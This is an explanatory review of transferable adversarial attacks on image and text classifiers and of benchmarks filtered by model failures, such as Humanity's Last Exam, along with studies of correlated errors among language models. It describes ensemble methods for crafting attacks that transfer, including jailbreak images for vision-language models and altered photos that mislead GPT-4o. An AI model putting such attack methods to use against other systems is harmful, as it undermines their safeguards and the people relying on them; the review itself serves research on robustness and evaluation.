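Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested whether an altered image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. They used five networks trained on ImageNet: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. All five classified the 100 original photos correctly, so any later error came from the alteration. When the researchers altered the photos to fool one network, the others still classified 5 to 39% of them correctly. When they altered the photos to fool four networks together, the fifth classified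 at most 6% correctly, even though the alterations were smaller.

They also tried to make the networks give one particular wrong label. When the attack was computed on a single network, the others gave that label to at most 4% of the photos. When it was computed on four, the held-out network gave it to 38 to 46% of the photos if it was a ResNet, 24% if it was VGG-16 and 11% if it was GoogLeNet. The ensembles used against a held-out ResNet included two other ResNets, which probably helped. Even the networks in the ensemble gave the intended label to only 63 to 99% of the photos, because the program optimized their average output.

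Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) used transfer for defense in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. A model that trains on quick attacks against itself can learn to weaken those attacks without becoming harder to fool, so they also trained their models on attacks computed on other, fixed models. This made their models more robust to attacks transferred from held-out models, and one of these models won the first round of a 2017 defense competition. But by 2020, a better attack had cut the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet model to 22%. Low transfer can therefore result from a weak search, even if the models share a vulnerability.

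### Sixty-three text classifiers

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, ran a much larger comparison on text. They trained 63 classifiers to sort AG News articles by topic and to tell positive from negative movie reviews. Sixty had older designs: LSTMs, which read a text in order; BiLSTMs, which read it in both directions; and CNNs, which look for patterns in short stretches of it. These models also differed in their number of layers, their initial word representations, and whether they took in words, characters or both. The other three were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

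Two attack programs replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The table gives results for one of the programs on AG News. Each number is the percentage of successful attacks on the row's models that also fooled the column's models. "BERT family" means the three pretrained transformers.

| Attacked model | LSTM | BiLSTM | CNN | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
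| BiLSTM | 38.7 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| CNN | 34.3 | 33.4 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| BERT family | 35.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

Each kind of model was most vulnerable to attacks computed on its own kind. The BERT family erred 25.8 points less often than the LSTMs on attacks against LSTMs, but 3.9 points more often on attacks against the BERT family. These gaps add up to a crossed difference of nearly 30 points, compared with about 8 for BERT and RoBERTa on human-written questions. But the BERT family differs from the LSTMs in pretraining and how it splits words, as well as in architecture.

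Yuan and colleagues separated some of these factors by changing one at a time and comparing the result with transfer to a retrained copy. With the same program on AG News, changing how the model splits text lowered transfer by 28.6 points, and changing the architecture lowered it by 19.7. Changing the initial word representations or the number of layers lowered it by less than 10 points each. The order was the same with the other program, but none of the differences exceeded 5 points. The effect of architecture therefore depends heavily on how the program searches.

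### Choosing the members

Yuan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to choose ensembles whose attacks would transfer widely. The algorithm starts with random groups of models. To score a group, it finds the highest rate at which any member's attacks fool each model in the pool of 63, then averages these rates. It merges high-scoring groups, draws new groups from the merged sets, sometimes swaps in another model, and repeats. The scores use only transfer rates between pairs of models, so the algorithm doesn't have to attack every candidate ensemble.

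Attacks on the chosen ensembles fooled outside models more often than attacks on single models did. In some cases they did better than the average for attacks computed on a retrained copy of the target. The gains shrank once an ensemble had more than six members. The algorithm's choices usually beat those of a senior researcher who deliberately picked dissimilar models, especially when the ensembles were small.

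The algorithm chose five six-member ensembles across three tasks. Each contained an LSTM or BiLSTM, a CNN, and RoBERTa, and none contained BERT or ALBERT. One recurrent network, one CNN and one pretrained transformer seem to be a useful core, although the selection doesn't show how much each member contributed. Because 60 of the 63 models had older designs, an ensemble's attacks could score well on average while rarely fooling the BERT family.

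### Word swaps that work on many models

Yuan and colleagues then distilled the attacks into general rules. Each rule replaces a word with a particular synonym in texts that have a given label. They ranked the rules by how much each swap changed the ensemble's scores, averaged over the training texts. They could apply the rules to new texts without querying the target model, changing up to 30% of the words. Replacing "keep" with "preserve" and "President" with "Chairman" in one news article about tax cuts made all 63 models misclassify it.

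Such rules might exploit a weakness of the models or a peculiarity of the training data that they all share. In the movie reviews, for example, "toilet" was associated only with the negative label and "bathroom" only with the positive one. The swap will mislead any model that learns this association, whatever its architecture. To test this explanation, Yuan and colleagues made a second set of rules without a model, using only the associations between words and labels in the training data. The table shows the percentage of texts on which each set succeeded.

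| | AG News, all 63 models | AG News, BERT | Reviews, all 63 models | Reviews, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from the ensemble | 69.0 | 33.0 | 87.7 | 58.3 |
| Rules from word associations | 39.6 | 19.7 | 79.0 | 45.1 |

The associations alone achieved 90% of the ensemble rules' success rate on the reviews and 57% on AG News. This suggests that much of the shared weakness comes from the data, particularly for the reviews. Yuan and colleagues attribute the ensemble rules' advantage to the models' own characteristics and to the context of each swap. A success rate for random synonym swaps would make the comparison clearer, because changing almost a third of the words in a text may fool some models whichever synonyms the program picks.

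Some swaps also change the meaning. One rule replaces "average" with "mediocre" in positive reviews, and a reader might reasonably find the new review less positive. This matters more for inference, where one word can change the label. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on SNLI, their rules succeeded on 68 to 74% of items against three models outside the pool, including XLNet. In some of those cases, the swap may have changed the correct label and the model may have answered correctly.

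If the weakness comes from the data, the class that shares it is models trained on that dataset. Training the same architectures on different data would help separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports a small test of this kind, using short phrases that mislead a classifier when added to many different texts. Phrases computed on an LSTM trained on one set of movie reviews lowered the accuracy of another LSTM, trained on different reviews, by 18 to 34%. They also lowered the accuracy of a BERT model trained on the original reviews by 14 to 51%. The weakness was not confined to one dataset or one architecture, but the reviews in the two datasets were presumably written in similar ways.

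### Fragile features of the data

The best-known explanation for transfer is also based on the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but a model trained only for accuracy is likely to learn them. Different architectures trained on the same data can learn the same patterns, so a change that reverses one pattern can make all of the models misclassify the input.

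If this explanation is right, an attack that transfers between models is evidence of a real pattern in the data, even when the altered image looks unchanged to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) credits Ilyas and colleagues with showing that such fragile features can account for much or even all of the high accuracy of image classifiers. It adds that fragile features come from the same underlying patterns as sturdier ones, and so may be less alien to people than they seem.

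*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that two models don't need to represent inputs the same way internally for an attack to transfer. In the argument, a network's output is f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x, a list of numbers, and w holds the weights that turn this list into an output. A second network can have the same representation and weights, both rotated in the same way. The two networks then give the same output for every input, so any change to x changes both outputs equally.

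Suppose someone instead adds δ directly to the representation φ(x), choosing δ to do the most harm to the first network. If the rotation is random, the harm to the second network, as a fraction of the harm to the first, averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√H. For RoBERTa-Large, whose representations have H = 1,024 numbers, the standard deviation is about 3%. The change is as likely to help the second network as to hurt it.

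Real networks don't match this ideal exactly. Yanpei Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were nearly perpendicular, which would be impossible if the networks computed the same function. But when they plotted how far one photo could change before each network misclassified it, the boundaries lined up well. An attack can therefore transfer even when the most damaging direction differs between networks.

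### Where transfer fails

Training models on the same data doesn't guarantee that they share vulnerabilities, even when the rest of the training recipe is the same. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on small transformers trained to infer a linear rule from examples. The attacks altered some of the examples so that the model would predict a chosen wrong number. Between models that differed only in their random seed, the attacks transferred well with three or six layers but progressively worse with more, although the models did about equally well on ordinary problems. This is limited evidence, because the task is artificial and forcing a chosen answer is harder than causing any error.

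Transfer also depends on the direction. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, attacks on the BERT family fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time, while attacks on LSTMs fooled the BERT family only 19.0% of the time. Li, Domico and colleagues (2023), in *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, found the same asymmetry with images: attacks computed on a vision transformer transferred to CNNs much better than the reverse. They tested only one pure vision transformer, so it was never tested against attacks computed on another model of its type, whereas each of the two CNNs was. This makes the transformer look more robust than it may be, but it can't explain why its attacks transferred so well.

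The changes that fool a stronger model may all fool weaker models too, while the weaker models also have other weaknesses. This would also fit the results of Bartolo and colleagues, in which every model did worse on human-written questions that had fooled a stronger one. Transfer in one direction therefore can't establish that two models have the same weaknesses.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked an ensemble of eight models that take in both images and text. They computed images that made all eight give harmful answers, but the images failed on every model outside the ensemble. They found transfer only to models nearly identical to the attacked ones. So even the strictest acceptance rule, that every member must fail, doesn't guarantee that a computed attack will work on models outside the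 ensemble.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image enters such a model much like a change to its internal representation, a kind of change that rarely transfers between models. This explanation is incomplete, because other altered images do transfer between models of this kind. Those attacks usually aim to make a model identify a different object, which may depend on visual features that many models share.

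### More members, and more kinds of them

In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, a different group, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), measured how transfer grows with the size of a mixed ensemble. They computed attacks on ensembles of 1 to 64 image classifiers drawn from many architectures, then tested them on held-out classifiers of other designs. The success rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of members, so going from 32 members to 64 added about as much as going from one to two. The pattern must level off as success approaches 100%, and it may depend on shared training data, since all the classifiers were trained on ImageNet.

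Larger ensembles need a better search method than plain averaging. Chuan Liu and colleagues found that as they added members, the members' gradients increasingly cancelled out, until the search stalled. The logarithmic pattern appeared only with methods that reduce this cancellation. A 2026 review, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, also concludes that giving every member equal weight is not the best approach.

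Chuan Liu and colleagues drew their ensembles at random from a varied pool, so larger ensembles were also more varied. Two 2025 studies help to separate the effects of size and variety. Gupta and colleagues attacked one, three, five or seven ResNets that differed only in their random seed, and the number of models made no apparent difference to transfer. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, removing half of the models of one kind from a mixed ensemble had little effect on transfer to that kind or to others, but having different kinds was crucial. Adding another architecture therefore seems to help transfer more than adding another seed, and ANLI's ensembles varied only the seed.

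These attacks also work on commercial systems. Using 12 versions of CLIP, a model that links images to text, Chuan Liu and colleagues altered photos so that GPT-4o's descriptions mentioned a cat 99% of the time. The rate was 52% when the target was a car. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that images computed on an ensemble of public CLIP models still mislead closed production models.

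As Chuan Liu and colleagues added models to their ensembles, the alterations began to look like the target object. The 2026 study also links strong transfer to visible features of the target. This makes the attacks look less specific to particular models, but it also makes it less clear that the models are wrong, since a model that labels a photo a cat is partly right if the alteration has added a faint cat.

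### From altered inputs to new sentences

Transfer rates from computed attacks don't predict how often human-written items will transfer. The rates depend on how much the program may change the input and how well it searches, and neither has a clear equivalent for a person writing a new sentence. A computed attack also starts from an input that the model handled correctly, so the change must have caused the error. An ANLI hypothesis has no such original, so the model may have failed because of one misleading word or because it lacked the skill the item requires.

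The two methods also differ in how easily they fool several models at once. The program used by Schaeffer and colleagues needed about as many steps to fool eight models as to fool one. It could adjust a whole image to fool all eight, so their joint failure was little evidence of a shared weakness. An ANLI writer had only a few tries and saw one model's answer at a time. If a sentence written that way fooled eight different architectures, coincidence would be a much less likely explanation than with the images, and a wrong label or a hard example would be a more likely one.

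## Questions that several current language models all fail

People now use adversarial collection to build exams for the strongest language models. Experts write questions, and the organizers keep only those that several models from different companies fail. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. The models used to screen HLE's questions came from three companies, whereas ANLI's RoBERTa ensembles contained copies of one model.

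### How HLE's organizers chose the questions

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* from nearly 1,000 experts, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Contributors received $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, and the rest require a short, exact answer.

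Each question first went to four models: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Questions without images also went to OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, so for most questions, four of the six models were OpenAI's. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess.

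That is the appendix's rule for multiple-choice questions, but the main text requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing. The two rules agree when there are six models and five options, because one correct answer out of six is 17% and guessing would give 20%. With more options, or with only the four models that accept images, the main text's rule would reject any question that even one model got right.

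Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 passed. Experts then reviewed the questions in two rounds, and the organizers published 2,500 and kept others in a private set. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organizers encouraged the writer to change the question, for example by adding options, so some attempts were probably new versions of earlier questions.

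### Scores inside and outside the filter

Phan and colleagues tested eight models on the finished exam. They had used four of these models to select the questions, so the other four provide a small transfer test. The table gives accuracy on the text-only questions. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer.

| Model | Company | Role | Reasoning model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
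| GPT-4o | OpenAI | In-loop | No | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | In-loop | No | 4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | In-loop | No | 4.6 |
| Grok 2 | xAI | Held-out | No | 3.2 |
| o1 | OpenAI | In-loop | Yes | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | Held-out | Yes | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Held-out | Yes | 8.5 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | OpenAI | Held-out | Yes | 13.4 |

The held-out models averaged 7.9% and the in-loop models 4.8%, but three of the four held-out models were reasoning models, compared with one of the four in-loop models. Within each type, the held-out models had little advantage. Grok 2 scored between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-R1's lead over o1 was less than one standard error. Only o3-mini did clearly better, although it came from the company that supplied most of the opponents. Its lead over o1 was mainly in mathematics, where it scored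 18.6% and o1 scored 7.4%. In biology and medicine, o3-mini scored 10.0% and o1 scored 8.1%.

The in-loop models scored above zero, partly because of the exception for multiple-choice questions. Phan and colleagues note that a model can also answer the same question differently on different tries. They kept the questions that an in-loop model got right the second time, and they warn that small differences near zero mean little.

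The failures therefore transferred almost completely to other models of early 2025. This is weaker evidence of a shared weakness than it would be on ANLI, where a score well below one third shows a tendency toward particular wrong answers. On HLE, a model without the relevant knowledge scores almost zero on the exact-answer questions and gains at most 4.8 points by guessing on the rest. Scores can hardly fall below that, so they don't show whether a model tends toward the same wrong answers as the in-loop models or only lacks the knowledge to answer correctly.

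To show that a weakness is specific to a class of models, researchers would also need to test comparable models outside the class. If the class is all large language models, only people could serve as the comparison, because nothing else can take an exam this broad. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, which suggests that the questions are answerable, though not necessarily easy.

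### From 8% to 55%

Scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* rose quickly. The best result in January 2026 was 38.3%, by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, according to an article from the University of Sydney (2026). Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4% by February 12, according to Live Science. Claude Fable 5 had reached 55.5% by August 2026 on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which covers 2,158 text-only questions. Newer models have come out since.

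In-loop models from Google and Anthropic scored below 5%, but later large language models from the same companies got about half of the questions right. So on most of the questions, at least, the filter had found a weakness of the older generation rather than a lasting weakness of language models.

The rise doesn't show whether a weakness or ordinary difficulty caused those failures, since better models would overcome either. Some of the rise may also come from preparation for this exam. The University of Sydney article argues that developers optimize their models for leaderboards, and HLE's public questions have been online since early 2025. The organizers held back a private set of questions to detect this kind of overfitting. If new models scored about as well on the private set, preparation would be a poor explanation for the rise.

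### Errors in the answer key

Questions with incorrect answer keys can also pass the filter. HLE's reviewers could easily miss these errors because they didn't have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

Phan and colleagues had experts audit two samples of 200 questions before release. After the first audit, they removed or revised questions with problems like those it had found, and the second audit estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4%. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse argued that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Phan and colleagues then organized another review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found disagreement on about 18%. The figure was 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating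 with corrections and new questions.

In a larger review, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions with outside experts and several language models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One original question concerned speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question asked how often the target accepts the draft when both are the same model. The answer key gave a rate below one, because different hardware routines produce slightly different numbers. The correct theoretical answer is exactly one, so models that applied the method correctly were marked wrong.

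Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation of the answer, which doesn't affect scores. The table shows how changes to the question or the answer affected the scores of four of the models Zhai and colleagues tested. The last column is an estimate from their figures.

| Accuracy (%) | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected | Other questions (estimate) |
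|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 | 36 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 | 24 |

For each of these models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, Zhai and colleagues must have changed the question or answer in about 26% of the text-only set. That share is well above the 15.4% disagreement rate, although some of the changes fixed ambiguous wording or notation.

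After correction, the changed questions were easier than the rest for three of the four models, and much easier for Grok 4.1. The filter could have produced this difference, because it removes easy questions only if the answer key is right. The reviewers' use of language models to check answers and suggest repairs could also have contributed, since it may have pulled the new key toward answers that models tend to give. Another possible reason is that the rest include the 689 uncertain questions, some of which may still have wrong answers in the key. Running GPT-4o and the other in-loop models on the corrected questions would show how many of their correct answers were originally marked as failures.

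These errors also make the exam understate recent progress. If Claude Fable 5 gets about 20% of the flawed questions right under the original key, as the best models did in the tests by Zhai and colleagues, its overall score of 55.5% implies that it answers about 68% of the other questions correctly.

### Easy questions that models still miss

A shared failure on a question that anyone can answer would be better evidence of a weakness, because the question's difficulty couldn't explain the failure. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 prompts that are simple for people, some with images. They favored prompts that it would be surprising for a leading model to fail. One is a picture of several coffee mugs, with the question of how many of those in front aren't steaming.

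Several models from different providers failed this prompt. Of the wrong answers that 18 models gave, 73% involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual perception than on text. Weak perception could therefore plausibly be a weakness that current language models share across companies.

But the best models don't fail these prompts consistently. The top five got 96 to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues grouped the prompts into families of four related ones, and these models succeeded at least once in every family. They succeeded consistently across a family only 85.8% of the time on average. A filter that runs each model once on a prompt can't distinguish occasional errors from consistent ones.

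Requiring several models to fail the same question filters out most chance errors, provided the errors are independent across models. If three models each make a chance error on 3% of tries, all three will do so on the same question about once in 37,000 tries.

### How often two models make the same mistake

HLE's scores show how often models fail, but not whether they give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures this on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Besides the 349 open models described earlier, it covers 71 models, many of them commercial, from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two of these 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options.

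On HELM, sharing a company raised this rate by only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. By the study's regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well the résumé and job description matched in 1,800 pairs, and the more accurate models again made more similar errors.

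*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also shows that models from different companies aren't necessarily independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two, but this level of agreement suggests a common origin. An ensemble that included one of them would gain almost nothing from adding the other.

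*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with capability, using a measure called CAPA. Counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions. CAPA adjusts for accuracy and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Unlike the simpler measure above, it also uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options.

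Mislabelled questions could produce part of this trend. They make up a larger share of a more accurate model's apparent errors, and accurate models agree on these questions because their answers are correct.

Gorbett and colleagues find shared errors without relying on an answer key. They give a model a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both accept both claims share an error. After correcting for a general tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that when two models accepted the same false claim, both also accepted its opposite in 30 to 78% of cases. Wrong labels can't explain those shared errors. The check misses shared errors in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model is then consistent.

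*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models studied got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000 in the MMLU-Pro test. Each question has nine wrong options. If the models had picked among these at random, about 23% would have chosen the most common wrong answer. Across the 160 questions, the actual share was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100%.

On some of these questions, the models answered much as if they were guessing, as they would if the questions were simply hard. On others, nearly all the models gave the same answer. That answer could be a common misconception, or it could be correct and the question mislabelled, so the answer keys most need checking on the questions where the models agree most.

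### Why nine models can be worth two

Correlated errors reduce what each new member adds to an ensemble. Suppose k models have the same error rate, and the average correlation between two models' errors is φ. If σ² is the variance of one model's errors, the variance of the models' average error is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k.

With n independent models it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that the ensemble is worth:

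n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

If φ is zero, n equals k. If φ is positive, n approaches 1/φ as k grows, so ten thousand models with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to at most 2.5 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to natural language inference, the task used in ANLI. Nine models from seven companies labelled 1,000 MNLI items, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority label of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent models. The equivalent number was 2.35 for SNLI items and 2.48 for a related task with two labels. If HLE's six text opponents had the same average correlation, they would be equivalent to about two independent models.

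A majority vote of the nine models scored 72.0%, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Many of these joint errors went in the same direction. The human majority labeled only 16.5% of the items as contradictions, but "contradiction" made up 51% of the wrong answers on the items that every model missed. Models from seven companies share a tendency to answer "contradiction" where most people don't, a pattern that random guessing would not produce and that HLE's scores can't reveal.

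Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94% to difficulty, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and items that people find easy can still be hard for models. The sample also deliberately included many disputed items. On some of these, the models may have chosen a reasonable label that a large minority of annotators also chose.

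### When every model fails

The formula for n describes averages and votes. A rule that requires every model to fail a question depends instead on the share of questions that all the models miss. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations can't determine this share when there are three or more models.

For example, suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, so the pairwise correlations are zero. In one case, all three models could fail on a quarter of the questions and exactly one could fail on each of the rest. In another, no model could fail on a quarter of the questions and exactly two could fail on each of the rest. The error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, but a filter that requires all three models to fail would keep a quarter of the questions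 in the first case and none in the second.

Chen measured how often 15 models from nine companies all failed the same question, and found that they did on 3.0% of 200 questions from MMLU-Pro. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have failed together on only about one question in 33,000, even if each model had been wrong half the time. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.402 when they came from the same company and 0.380 when they came from different companies, so replacing one company's model with another's would have made the errors only slightly more independent.

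Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%, and more flexible versions predicted 2.3 to 2.6%. The observed rate is about 2.5 times the first prediction, but this ratio is uncertain, with a 90% range of 1.7 to 3.4, because it depends on so few problems. Chen concludes that some common cause makes all the models fail together more often than expected from their pairwise correlations.

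How often all the models fail also depends on the question format. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models failed on 12.7% of them. Such joint failures were much rarer with options, presumably because at least one of many models is likely to guess correctly. A filter that requires every model to fail will therefore probably accept a larger share of exact-answer questions than of multiple-choice ones. Three quarters of the questions in HLE are exact-answer.

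Chen's measurements don't show why all 67 models fail the same 17 problems. The problems may be too hard for the models or contain a trap that misleads all of them. Every model would also fail if the answer key were wrong or the grader rejected a correct answer in an unexpected form. With only 17 problems, a mathematician could solve each one and compare the result with the key and the models' answers.
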